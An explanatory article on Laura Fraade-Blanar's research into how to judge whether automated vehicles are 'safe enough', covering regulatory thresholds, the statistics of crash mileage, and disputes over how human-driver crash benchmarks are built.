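# Laura Fraade-Blanar on acceptable risk and human-driver benchmarks for automated vehicles

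## Laura Fraade-Blanar's work and the possible meanings of "safe enough"

Laura Fraade-Blanar is a traffic-safety researcher who studies how to tell whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads. She has a doctorate in public health from the University of Washington. Her biography for a 2023 conference session, *Fighting for Safety*, describes her work as applying injury epidemiology, which studies crashes much as other epidemiologists study disease, by counting cases and exposure and comparing rates. She held research posts at Johns Hopkins Hospital, the Americas office of the World Health Organization, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research institution, before joining Waymo, the driverless-car company that began as a Google project. She was a senior safety researcher there in July 2023, and in May 2025 *Determining Absence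 of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, still listed her among the company's authors.

An automated vehicle (AV) does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. The hardware and software that do the driving make up the automated driving system (ADS). Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developers built it for, such as certain streets in daylight without heavy rain.

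An automated vehicle will sometimes crash, as human drivers do. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a December 2025 Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts US road deaths in 2024 at 39,345, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept from an automated vehicle, and then find out whether a particular vehicle stays within that limit. Fraade-Blanar's publications deal with both tasks.

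Nearly all of Fraade-Blanar's publications have co-authors, and the positions in them are shared. At RAND she wrote a short 2017 paper on federal vehicle standards, then worked on two longer reports, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018) and *Safe enough*, by Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2020). Uber's self-driving unit requested both. According to the introduction to *Safe enough*, the unit asked in 2017 for a way to measure safety that favoured no vendor or technology, and in 2019 asked how a developer could establish that its vehicles were acceptably safe. Her Waymo papers, from 2023 on, cover human-driver benchmarks, the approval of new software and, in *Being good (at driving)*, by Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), what good driving is. So a company with an interest in the results either requested most of this work or employed the people who did it.

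### Why a legal car can still be a dangerous one

U.S. states license drivers and write traffic laws, while the federal government regulates vehicles through the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, 73 rules on such things as brakes, side-impact protection and fuel systems. An automated vehicle (AV) is also its own driver, so it spans both areas of regulation. *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards* (2017), by Fraade-Blanar and Kalra, starts from this overlap. It was written while Congress was debating how to let more AVs onto the market.

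The debate was mostly about exemptions. A manufacturer could already sell up to 2,500 non-standard vehicles a year for two years, typically by showing that the new design was at least as safe as the standard required. Developers wanted a much higher cap, and one proposal would have raised it straight to 100,000. Federal regulators had long used this safety test, but only for modest changes. In 2004, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) let three manufacturers sell motorcycles with the rear brake on the left handlebar instead of under the right foot, after they showed that people could ride them just as safely.

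Without a person at the controls, it is hard to say what an equivalent test would be. Some people proposed testing the vehicle and the driver separately, by checking that an AV's cameras show as much as a driver's mirrors do and then giving the software a road test like the one learner drivers take. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra reply that the two can't be separated, because vehicle and driver are now one integrated system. They imagine an AV that meets every federal standard but drives straight into the nearest wall. Its maker could sell it without asking for an exemption. They grant that NHTSA would soon have it off the market, but testing against the standards would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

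This argument concerns only whether the rules are sufficient. A strong door protects passengers whoever is driving. Fraade-Blanar and Marjory Blumenthal, *Safe Enough*'s lead author, repeat the wall example in a 2020 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* But they also accept that many crashworthiness rules apply to AVs unchanged. The rules did not set any requirement for how well a car perceives its surroundings and responds to them.

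Instead of bigger exemptions, the 2017 paper proposes a separate federal process for any vehicle that can drive itself, including those that comply with the existing standards. A manufacturer would first submit evidence from supervised driving, test tracks and simulation. NHTSA would then allow a small number of vehicles and monitor their performance. It would raise the limit once the fleet had met the safety requirements for a period, and eventually remove it.

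Fraade-Blanar and Kalra consider an initial cap of 5,000 vehicles. If each drives 12,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 60 million miles, which they estimate is enough to show whether it crashes at least 10 percent less often than human drivers. That is too few miles to show much about deaths, which are far rarer. A cap of 20,000 gives 240 million miles and more precise estimates, but puts four times as many unproven cars on the road. Drug regulators face the same trade-off, and Fraade-Blanar and Kalra borrow their solution of expanding trials as confidence grows.

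It calls current human driving a reasonable point of comparison, but treats it as a policy question whether AVs should be slightly better than the average driver, much better, or even worse.

### Measurement, process and threshold

*Safe Enough* addresses that question. The team consulted developers, government observers, safety researchers and nonprofit organisations, and sorted what it heard into three approaches. Blumenthal describes them in *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, a slide presentation of the findings.

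One approach is to measure safety directly, which Blumenthal calls the gold standard, though an elusive one. The most convincing measures are lagging measures, which count harm that has already happened, but AVs had driven too few miles to provide them. That left leading measures, which count driving events thought to predict harm, and these were still immature.

Another approach is to look at process, such as whether the developer follows technical standards, has a sound safety culture, and has a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Good process makes up for some of what nobody can yet measure. But outsiders can't see much of it, and it leaves some doubt about how the car will behave in situations no one anticipated.

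The remaining approach is to set a threshold that the evidence has to meet. *Safe Enough* recommends a mix of all three approaches because each depends on the others. A crash rate means little until someone decides what rate would be acceptable, and a threshold is no use without measurements and process records to compare with it. The presentation shows the combination as a staircase. At each step, a developer gathers both kinds of evidence, compares them with the threshold for that step, and moves up to a harder one.

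Thresholds come in three kinds. The table gives Blumenthal's ratings of each, with claims of the sort that her presentation uses as illustrations.

| Threshold | Example of a claim | As a concept | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | AVs have fewer fatal crashes per 100 million miles than the average human driver | Strong | Weak |
| The best the technology can do | The developer's safety case shows that the system is as safe as possible | In development | In development |
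| An absolute goal | AVs brake hard less than once per million miles | Weak | Strong |

The human comparison rates well as a concept because everybody understands it. People already share the road with human drivers, so a machine that does less harm looks like an improvement. The comparison is harder to apply. "Human driver" could mean the average driver, with drunk and exhausted drivers included in the average, or a careful driver, which is a much stricter test. An AV that drives only on certain streets in good weather also has to be compared with the human crash rate for those streets in that weather, and such data were scarce in 2020.

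The second kind of threshold, the best that the technology can do, requires no data on human drivers. The presentation's examples are a driving test and the engineering principle known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer keeps reducing risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The threshold then becomes stricter as the technology improves. One weakness is that the best available system might still drive badly. Another is that the developer knows more than anyone else about what is practicable.

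Absolute goals are easier to check than a comparison with human drivers, but harder to justify. Anyone with the data can check whether a fleet meets a fixed number, without working out how people would have driven on the same roads. Vision Zero, the policy goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads, is easy to state, but as a condition of entry it would keep every vehicle out, and Blumenthal comments on this group of goals that life is full of risk. A goal that is easy to check can also reward the wrong behaviour. Hard braking is a fault when the road is clear but correct when a child runs out, so a car could meet the limit in the table by failing to brake when it should.

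The categories overlap a little. Blumenthal lists GAMAB, a French railway principle, under absolute goals, but it requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, which sounds a lot like the comparison with human drivers.

*Safe Enough* still supports comparing AVs with people. It recommends that governments fund research and data on human drivers so that good comparisons within an ODD become possible. The authors chose to improve the threshold that people find convincing rather than adopt the one that is easy to use, and Fraade-Blanar's later work on benchmarks at Waymo continues that effort.

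### What persuades the public

The team also tested what kind of evidence ordinary people find convincing. They showed members of the American Life Panel, a standing survey panel, patterns of evidence from eight sources. In each pattern, one green thumbs up meant that a source mostly showed AVs to be safe, and two meant that it strongly did. Red thumbs down meant the reverse, and a source could also provide no evidence. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each source influenced people's answers, then asked panel members to rank the sources directly.

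Crash rates came first both in people's own rankings of what influenced them and in the influence measured from their answers. The AV company's own position came last on both measures, just below friends and family. People ranked safety advocacy groups second and state and local government sixth, but the two traded places in measured influence. Near-miss rates were fourth on both measures.

The survey measures which evidence persuades people, and that evidence need not be good. Federal vehicle requirements came fifth in influence and third in the stated ranking, so the public gives some weight to a kind of compliance that, according to the 2017 argument, does not show how the car drives. The most persuasive evidence was the kind that AV developers were least able to produce in 2020. Company statements came last, which also bears on Fraade-Blanar's later papers, because she wrote them while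 working at an AV company. Scanlon and colleagues, who work there too, report that Waymo has released mileage and crash data for download since late 2024, and they call for independent researchers to have access to such data. The survey suggests that this access should count for more with the public than anything Waymo says about itself.

### What it costs to wait

Another way to choose a threshold is to estimate how many people would die under each option. Kalra and her colleague David Groves did this in RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. Fraade-Blanar was not an author, but the report contrasts naturally with *Safe Enough*. It compares allowing AVs once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

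*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, by Kalra and Groves, documents a model that calculates deaths in a given year as the miles people drive times their death rate, plus the miles AVs drive times theirs. The user, not the model, supplies the assumptions about how much travel grows, whether conventional cars get safer, how fast and how far AVs spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones.

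Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations. Over the long term the 10 percent policy saved more lives in every one, and in the short term in nearly all. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

- AVs go on sale in 2020, 10 percent safer than people. By 2035 they are about 90 percent safer, and after 40 years they cover 80 percent of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
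- AVs go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them sooner, and they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

The initial 10 percent safety advantage accounts for very little of that gap. If AVs cover a tenth of all miles and are 10 percent safer, total deaths fall by 1 percent. If they cover 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer, deaths fall by 72 percent. If they covered 80 percent of miles but were still only 10 percent safer, deaths would fall by only 8 percent. The case for allowing mediocre AVs on the road early therefore rests on the premise that they improve by driving a lot.

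In these two futures, AVs don't have to improve much faster by learning on the road. They become nearly perfect in 15 years with sales and in 20 without. Much of the difference in deaths seems to come from starting to replace the old fleet earlier, since replacing it takes decades in either case. Kalra and Groves looked for conditions under which waiting would not lead to more deaths. They found that deaths could be about equal if AVs improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but judged this implausible.

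Deployment has not followed either path. No one could buy a Level 4 car in 2020, and at the end of 2025, according to Scanlon and colleagues, such systems ran mainly in commercial fleets for ride-hailing, delivery and trucking. A curve for how quickly households replace their cars may be a poor guide to how fast a robotaxi company expands. This is a reason not to rely on figures like 1.1 million, though it does not overturn the comparison between early and late entry.

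The larger gap is public reaction. Kalra told RAND that a crash by even a relatively safe AV could set off a backlash that stopped the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. For this reason the authors do not recommend the policy that performs best in their model. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes them as saying that a bar just above the average driver may be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and that a middle ground, which they do not specify, may save the most lives.

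RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of the self-driving company Nuro and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. RAND said that neither he nor the companies influenced the work, which it paid for with gifts and its own income.

Every policy in the comparison also depends on a regulator being able to recognise a car that is 10 or 90 percent safer than a human driver before many such cars are on the road. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted method for doing this in 2017.

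## How many miles are needed, and what to measure before they exist

Counting crashes is the obvious way to tell whether a car is safer. It works fairly quickly for minor collisions but very slowly for deaths, because even human drivers cause so few deaths per mile.

The simplest case is a fleet that has never killed anyone. If its true death rate were L per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be e^(−Lm), which falls to 5 percent when Lm is about 3. So after 3/L miles without a death, an observer can rule out a rate of L or higher with 95 percent confidence. At one death per 100 million miles, close to the US rate, that takes 300 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to drive that far.

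An AV with half the human death rate could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 300 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of completing them without one.

Nidhi Kalra and the statistician Susan Paddock made this argument famous in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. They used a human death rate of 10.9 per billion miles, based on 2013 data. At that rate, the no-deaths test requires 275 million miles. Their reference case was an AV with a death rate 80 percent of the human one. They concluded that developers could not feasibly establish safety by test driving on public roads.

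### The power calculation

Once a fleet has had some crashes, the useful number is how many miles it must drive before a real difference from the human benchmark is likely to show up. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculates this mileage for crashes of different severity. Fraade-Blanar is the third of its six authors, all of them Waymo employees.

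They assume an AV's true crash rate is a known share of the human rate, and calculate how many miles would give an 80 percent chance (the statistical power) of detecting the difference. Their test is two-sided at the 0.05 level, so it can detect an AV that is worse than human drivers as well as one that is better, and it gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference.

The calculation treats crash counts as following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. Call the human rate L, the AV's rate rL and the distance m. Human drivers would average Lm crashes and the AV rLm. To stand out from chance with 80 percent power, the gap has to equal 1.96 standard deviations of the human count plus 0.84 of the AV's:

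(1 − r)Lm = 1.96√(Lm) + 0.84√(rLm)

Solving for the distance gives:

m = (1.96 + 0.84√r)² / (L(1 − r)²)

This formula reproduces the paper's mileages. For example, human-driven cars on US surface streets have 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. For an AV that has half as many, the formula gives 6.4 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 26 crashes and the AV 13. A vehicle that crashed at the human rate would rarely have as few as 16 crashes by chance, while the AV would have fewer than about 16 four times in five.

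If the AV halves the crash rate, the same 26 expected human crashes are needed at every severity, but fatal crashes take many more miles to accumulate. The table gives the paper's results in millions of miles, with the first and third rows adjusted for crashes not reported to the police.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | AV at 10% of human rate | AV at 25% | AV at 50% | AV at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
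| Any damage or injury | 19.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Police-reported | 4.10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 28.2 |
| Any injury | 1.76 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 65.6 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.11 | 56.3 | 92.8 | 240.4 | 1,065.1 |
| Death | 0.018 | 340.0 | 560.0 | 1,451.3 | 6,429.0 |

The last row counts vehicles in fatal crashes, whereas Kalra and Paddock counted people killed. In 2021, 42,939 people died on US roads, but 61,332 vehicles were in fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues argue that the vehicle count is the right match because an AV company records how often its own vehicles crash. Counting deaths instead, at one per 100 million miles, would raise the mileage needed to show that an AV has halved the rate from the table's 1.45 billion to 2.6 billion.

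The number of miles needed depends even more on the size of the improvement over human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's inputs give about 17 billion miles in the same formula, mostly because they assumed an AV only 20 percent better than people. Scanlon and colleagues accept that this may have been a prudent assumption when only early test data existed. But driverless cars have since shown much larger reductions in less severe crashes, and a larger difference takes far fewer miles to detect.

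In 2017, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra proposed an initial cap of 5,000 vehicles, which would drive 60 million miles in a year. They estimated that this would be enough to detect a 10 percent improvement. By the same formula, detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 38 million miles if every scrape counted, but 185 million if only police-reported crashes did.

Detecting that a fleet is less safe than human drivers takes just as long. A fleet with 25 percent more fatal crashes than human drivers would have to cover 7.5 billion miles for the same chance of detection. All these distances are somewhat too short because the paper leaves out the uncertainty in the mileage estimates and in the corrections for unreported crashes.

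A few hundred million AV miles can be enough for a comparison with human drivers, even though Americans drive trillions of miles each year. Waymo, for example, had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million driverless miles. The difference from human drivers would be statistically significant even if the human data covered only 10 million miles. Beyond 100 million, extra human miles add almost no precision, because the smaller AV record limits the comparison.

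### What to measure first

In 2018 no fleet had driven nearly enough miles to measure its rate of serious crashes. RAND's *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, on which Fraade-Blanar was first author, offers two substitutes to use in the meantime. One is to treat early crashes as case studies. Investigators can reconstruct what the car perceived and why it acted as it did, even though a single crash cannot establish a rate. Light contact with a scooter during development might be a warning of worse crashes after deployment. Fraade-Blanar and her co-authors wanted companies to share such lessons, though competitors have obvious reasons not to.

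The other substitute is leading measures. They are based on events that are much more common than crashes, so they give usable numbers after far fewer miles.

The best-known measure was the disengagement, when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. California required companies testing there to report disengagements, and RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018), a short summary by Blumenthal, attributes their wide use to that early requirement. The longer report gives several reasons to distrust them. Cautious drivers take over more often, and companies train their drivers differently. A company that wants a low number can encourage its drivers to wait, which makes testing more dangerous. As the system improves, drivers also get less practice and pay less attention.

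Some developers simulate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and count only the takeovers that prevented something bad. RAND's researchers point out that this replaces the driver's judgement with the simulator's. It might also make drivers too quick to intervene, since unnecessary takeovers would not be counted. They still see a use for measuring disengagements in a formal demonstration before launch, where a takeover could prevent a crash that would otherwise have counted. Disengagements cannot be used to compare automated vehicles with ordinary cars, which have no automated system to disengage.

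Traffic violations have better evidence behind them. Among human drivers, people who commit more violations go on to have more crashes, and failing to yield and disobeying signals are the strongest predictors. An AV can record its own violations, so the count need not depend on a police officer seeing them. But crossing a solid line is sometimes the safest way to avoid a crash. The link between violations and crashes may also exist in humans because people who run red lights are reckless in other ways, and so it may not hold for a program that misreads one unusual signal but otherwise drives well.

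The report proposes measuring "roadmanship", the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create, whether or not anyone breaks a law. A good measure of roadmanship would be objective and based on physics, reflect both the written and unwritten rules of the road, and distinguish whoever starts a dangerous situation from whoever reacts to it. Fraade-Blanar's later work at Waymo takes up a related idea called "drivership".

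Most existing measures fail on that last point. Time to collision, for example, is the number of seconds until impact if a vehicle continues on its path. When a driver cuts in front of an AV, the number drops even though the AV has done nothing wrong.

The authors think a "safety envelope" comes closest. This is a boundary around the vehicle, defined by distance, speed or time, and the measure records how often someone breaches it, who was responsible and how quickly the AV restores it. Their example comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. The rules require a safe distance ahead and to the side, respect for right of way, and caution where something blocks the view. The industry had not agreed on how big such an envelope should be, so a company could make its record look better by choosing a small one.

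Validating a leading measure would require evidence that it predicts harm. For AVs, that would mean comparing fleets or software versions in the same ODD and checking whether those with more envelope breaches later had more crashes. The RAND report adds that the link should hold in different circumstances, such as at both high and low speeds. It also calls for measures that are reliable, practical to collect and hard to manipulate.

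Leading measures are used because crash data are scarce, but validating them requires crash data. Minor crashes partly solve this problem, since a fleet accumulates enough of them within a few million miles. However, a measure that predicts minor crashes may not predict deaths. Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers was also difficult in 2018, because nobody routinely recorded roadmanship in ordinary cars. The authors suggest fitting instruments to a representative sample of those cars.

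### The evidence on deaths in late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes and acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in them.

At the national rate in the table, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over that distance. With so few expected, only a record of zero fatal crashes would differ significantly from theirs.

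The expected number of fatal crashes depends on where the cars drive. County rates in the 2023 benchmark paper range from 23.5 fatal-crash involvements per billion miles in Los Angeles to 39.5 in San Francisco. Applying these rates to Waymo's mileage, and using San Francisco's rate for the whole Bay Area, gives seven or eight expected fatal crashes instead of five.

A newer Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, not including Fraade-Blanar, provides more detailed benchmarks. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* uses 2023 data for the 50 largest US urban areas. The fatal crash rate in Memphis was 7.5 times the rate in Boston, so a fleet in Boston would have to drive 7.5 times as far as one in Memphis to demonstrate the same percentage improvement. Surface streets had 2.3 times the rate of freeways, and weekend nights had 6.2 times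 the rate of weekday daytimes. The researchers intend these benchmarks for use as fleets accumulate enough miles to be compared with them.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in his 2026 essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the industry is declaring victory too early. He says no company has enough data for a credible conclusion on fatality rates, and Waymo's own statement supports this.

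The reply relies on less severe outcomes. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That works out to about three crashes instead of 58, so no more than about three can have been fatal, excluding any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. Even three fatal crashes would be too many to rule out luck, since human drivers would have had only five to eight.

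Still, the injury figures make a human-level death rate look unlikely. Nationally, about one in six of the vehicles in this category is in a fatal crash. Waymo's cars have had so few severe crashes that nearly all of those crashes would have to be fatal for the death rate to match that of human drivers. That could happen if the software avoided ordinary collisions but failed badly at high speed or around pedestrians, and three crashes are too few to rule it out.

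Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any deaths that an automated vehicle might cause and a human driver would not.

Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to detect a reduction in deaths, if the reduction is very large. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million miles through March, which implies roughly 50 million in the following three months. At that pace Waymo would pass 340 million miles, the distance needed to detect a 90 percent reduction, in about November 2026. Detecting a 50 percent reduction would take until 2032.

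Many other operators do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can do this arithmetic for their fleets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This needs no mileage, but it cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

### When the driver keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the AV is the same driver from the first mile to the last. Developers update the software often, perhaps sometimes daily. If the count restarted with every update, it would never include enough miles to establish a rate. Restarting only after major updates would let the developer decide which updates are major.

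The 2018 RAND report suggests a running average that will "forgive but not forget":

Aₙ = W × Dₙ + (1 − W) × Aₙ₋₁

Here Dₙ is the latest period's crash rate, Aₙ₋₁ is the previous average and W is the weight on the latest period. With monthly periods and a W of 0.6, the latest month counts for 60 percent of the average, the one before for 24 percent and the one before that for about 10 percent. The influence of an old failure shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

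Because these weights discount older data, the average is only about as precise as 2.3 months of data, however long the fleet has been driving. For Waymo in spring 2026, that is about 40 million miles, which is plenty for injury crashes but less than the table requires for serious ones, even with a 90 percent reduction. At that fleet size, the average could never be precise enough to assess the death rate.

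Waymo instead pools all its driverless miles. It notes that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the technology's effect so far, but a much weaker guide to how the next release will perform. Koopman warns that any change in software, equipment or operating area can reduce the predictive value of past data. Waymo relies on separate checks to assess a new release before deploying it.

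A bad update would be hard to spot from severe-crash counts alone. About three severe crashes in 271 million miles works out to one every five months at the fleet's spring 2026 pace. An update that doubled that rate would add one crash every five months, and the developer would probably have replaced the software several times before anyone could detect the increase.

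## How a human-driver benchmark is built and disputed

A company knows how many miles its driverless cars have driven and how many crashes they have been in. Nobody keeps a matching record for human drivers, so researchers build a human-driver benchmark from police reports, which cover only some crashes, and highway agencies' estimates of mileage.

In 2018, RAND researchers sorted safety measures by whether comparable data exist for human drivers. Analysts can compare AVs with human drivers on police-reported crashes and police-recorded traffic violations, provided the mileage comes from the same operational design domain (ODD). To compare minor crashes, near misses and violations that no officer saw, they would first need to collect data from ordinary cars. Simulator and test-track results also require new human data, because few people have driven the same tests. Analysts cannot use disengagements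 to compare AVs with human drivers.

Police-reported crashes are the obvious place to start when building a human-driver benchmark. In the 2023 paper that Fraade-Blanar co-wrote at Waymo, Scanlon and colleagues identify five problems with using them.

### Five ways to get the human rate wrong

A common mistake is to count crashes when the AV company is counting vehicles. If two cars each drive a million miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in two million miles, or 0.5 crashes per million miles. But each driver has crashed once in a million miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per million. As with fatal crashes, the crashed-vehicle rate is the one to compare with an AV company's records. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.86 crashes and 3.29 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower number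 understates how often people crash by 44 percent.

AV companies and human drivers also have different reporting thresholds. When the paper came out, a federal order required AV operators to report every contact that caused any property damage. The threshold for a police report is $300 of damage in Arizona, $1,000 of damage in California, and a vehicle needing a tow in Pennsylvania. A scraped bumper could therefore count against an AV but not against a human driver. The federal regulator, NHTSA, moved its threshold closer to the police ones in June 2025.

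Underreporting is a separate problem, because many drivers don't call the police even when the damage is above the threshold. If a share u of crashes goes unreported, the true count is the police count divided by 1 − u. The police count of property-damage crashes therefore has to be multiplied by 2.5 if 60 percent are missing, and by 6.25 if 84 percent are.

NHTSA's estimate of about 60 percent draws on a telephone survey and insurance records. The 84 percent comes from a study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. The survey set no minimum for damage, while in the camera study researchers judged from video whether a crash had caused more than $1,500 of damage. In the Phoenix area, police reports covered 107,167 crashed passenger vehicles on surface streets in 2022. Correcting for unreported crashes, with a smaller adjustment for injury crashes, raises that total to 234,451 using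 the 60 percent estimate or 522,283 using the 84 percent estimate.

Because of this uncertainty, Scanlon and colleagues prefer benchmarks based on airbag deployments, serious injuries and deaths, which are harder for drivers to hide from the police. Even these benchmarks are incomplete. Hospital records in San Francisco showed that police had no report for 39 percent of severely injured vehicle occupants. Scanlon and colleagues also advise against counting tow-aways, since a robotaxi may need a tow just for a broken sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports this advice, with 791 crashes in which only the AV needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle needed one.

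ODD matching means comparing the AV with people who drive in similar conditions. Waymo's public service ran only on surface streets at the time, where passenger vehicles crash 19 percent more often per mile than on US roads as a whole. Scanlon and colleagues matched road type, vehicle type and county, but the mileage data did not let them match time of day, weather or traffic. These conditions can change the benchmark a lot. In their 2025 paper, they cite a San Francisco study in which the right benchmark rose to more than 30 percent above the county average once an AV fleet moved into busier areas.

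Finally, the crashes and the miles have to come from the same driving. According to the 2023 paper, Eric Teoh and David Kidd, in a 2017 study of Google's cars, counted human drivers' crashes on all roads but left out their miles on state-run roads such as freeways. Counting freeway crashes without freeway miles makes the human crash rate look higher than it is.

Most of the other errors make human drivers look safer than they are, so Waymo benefits from correcting them. The vehicle count is simple arithmetic that anyone can check, but the correction for unreported crashes depends much more on judgement.

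The table gives the paper's 2022 benchmarks for passenger vehicles on surface streets, in crashed vehicles per million miles. The Phoenix column covers Maricopa County.

| Outcome | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury, assuming 60% of damage-only crashes are unreported | 9.43 | 10.49 | 6.84 |
| Any damage or injury, assuming 84% are unreported | 21.0 | 17.6 | 13.8 |
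| Police-reported | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| Any injury, as reported | 1.24 | 3.98 | 1.54 |
| Any injury, corrected | 1.81 | 5.82 | 2.26 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

San Francisco has the highest rate in the first row, but Phoenix has the highest in the second, probably because California does not require police forces to send the state their reports of damage-only crashes. These make up 72 percent of crashes in the Phoenix data but only 33 percent in San Francisco's, so the larger multiplier applied to them raises San Francisco's total by less.

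### How the choice of benchmark moved academic results

These choices can reverse a conclusion. A hypothetical fleet that reports 10 contacts of any severity per million miles looks more than five times as dangerous as human drivers if the benchmark is the national rate of 1.86 police-reported crashes. The same fleet looks about twice as safe as human drivers if the benchmark is 19.8, the national crashed-vehicle rate for surface streets under the 84 percent assumption.

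In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee and colleagues made a comparison less favourable to AVs. They compared crashes that companies reported to California from AV tests with a safety driver on board to a national human crash rate. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the study counted human crashes instead of crashed vehicles and did not match reporting thresholds, location, vehicle type or road type. It also did not correct for unreported crashes. A safety driver can prevent some crashes, so the results are weak evidence of how safe a car is with nobody at the wheel.

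Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, used newer data in *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles*, presented at a conference in 2024. She compared the rate of AV crashes involving any damage or injury, whether or not a safety driver was present, to a national human rate that excluded interstates to adjust for road type. Scanlon and colleagues object that she too counted human crashes instead of crashed vehicles, and that her human data had a higher reporting threshold. On their national figures, those two choices would make the human rate about four to nine times too low. She also left out fatal crashes, which in effect counts those trips as safe, though such crashes are too rare to change the totals much.

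Chen and Shladover (2024) avoided several of these problems by comparing driverless cars with Uber and Lyft drivers, who do similar work. They used crash reports that the ride-hail companies had filed with a California regulator. The difference in reporting remained, because a driverless car's sensors can record minor contact that a human driver might never mention. Chen and Shladover acknowledged that the human crashes were probably underreported by comparison.

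People besides Waymo's critics have made the vehicle-counting mistake. Scanlon and colleagues' list includes a 2017 paper led by Francesca Favarò, who later worked with Fraade-Blanar at Waymo. That paper drew no conclusion about which kind of driver was safer.

In 2025 researchers from several of these camps published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. It sets out how to align crashes and mileage, and what a study should disclose. Scanlon is an author, as are Teoh and Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Fraade-Blanar is not an author.

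### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, IIHS published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Fraade-Blanar was not involved. The three researchers dealt with reporting differences by reading the companies' descriptions of AV crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than by estimating how many human-driver crashes were missing. At least two of the three had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

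Waymo had 64 crashes that counted in the comparison over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. The human rate is an average that weights each city by how much people drive there. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage instead lowers it to about 3.8, which hardly changes the result.

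The researchers' judgement matters more. They rejected 308 other Waymo crashes as too minor, and counting them all would have given Waymo a higher rate than human drivers. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308, which seems unlikely. Across all the companies in the study, the federal data recorded police involvement in only 16 percent of the rejected crashes. Adding 16 percent of Waymo's rejected crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3, still 44 percent below the human rate.

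| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes. Teoh told a local station there was too little data for an accurate comparison, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

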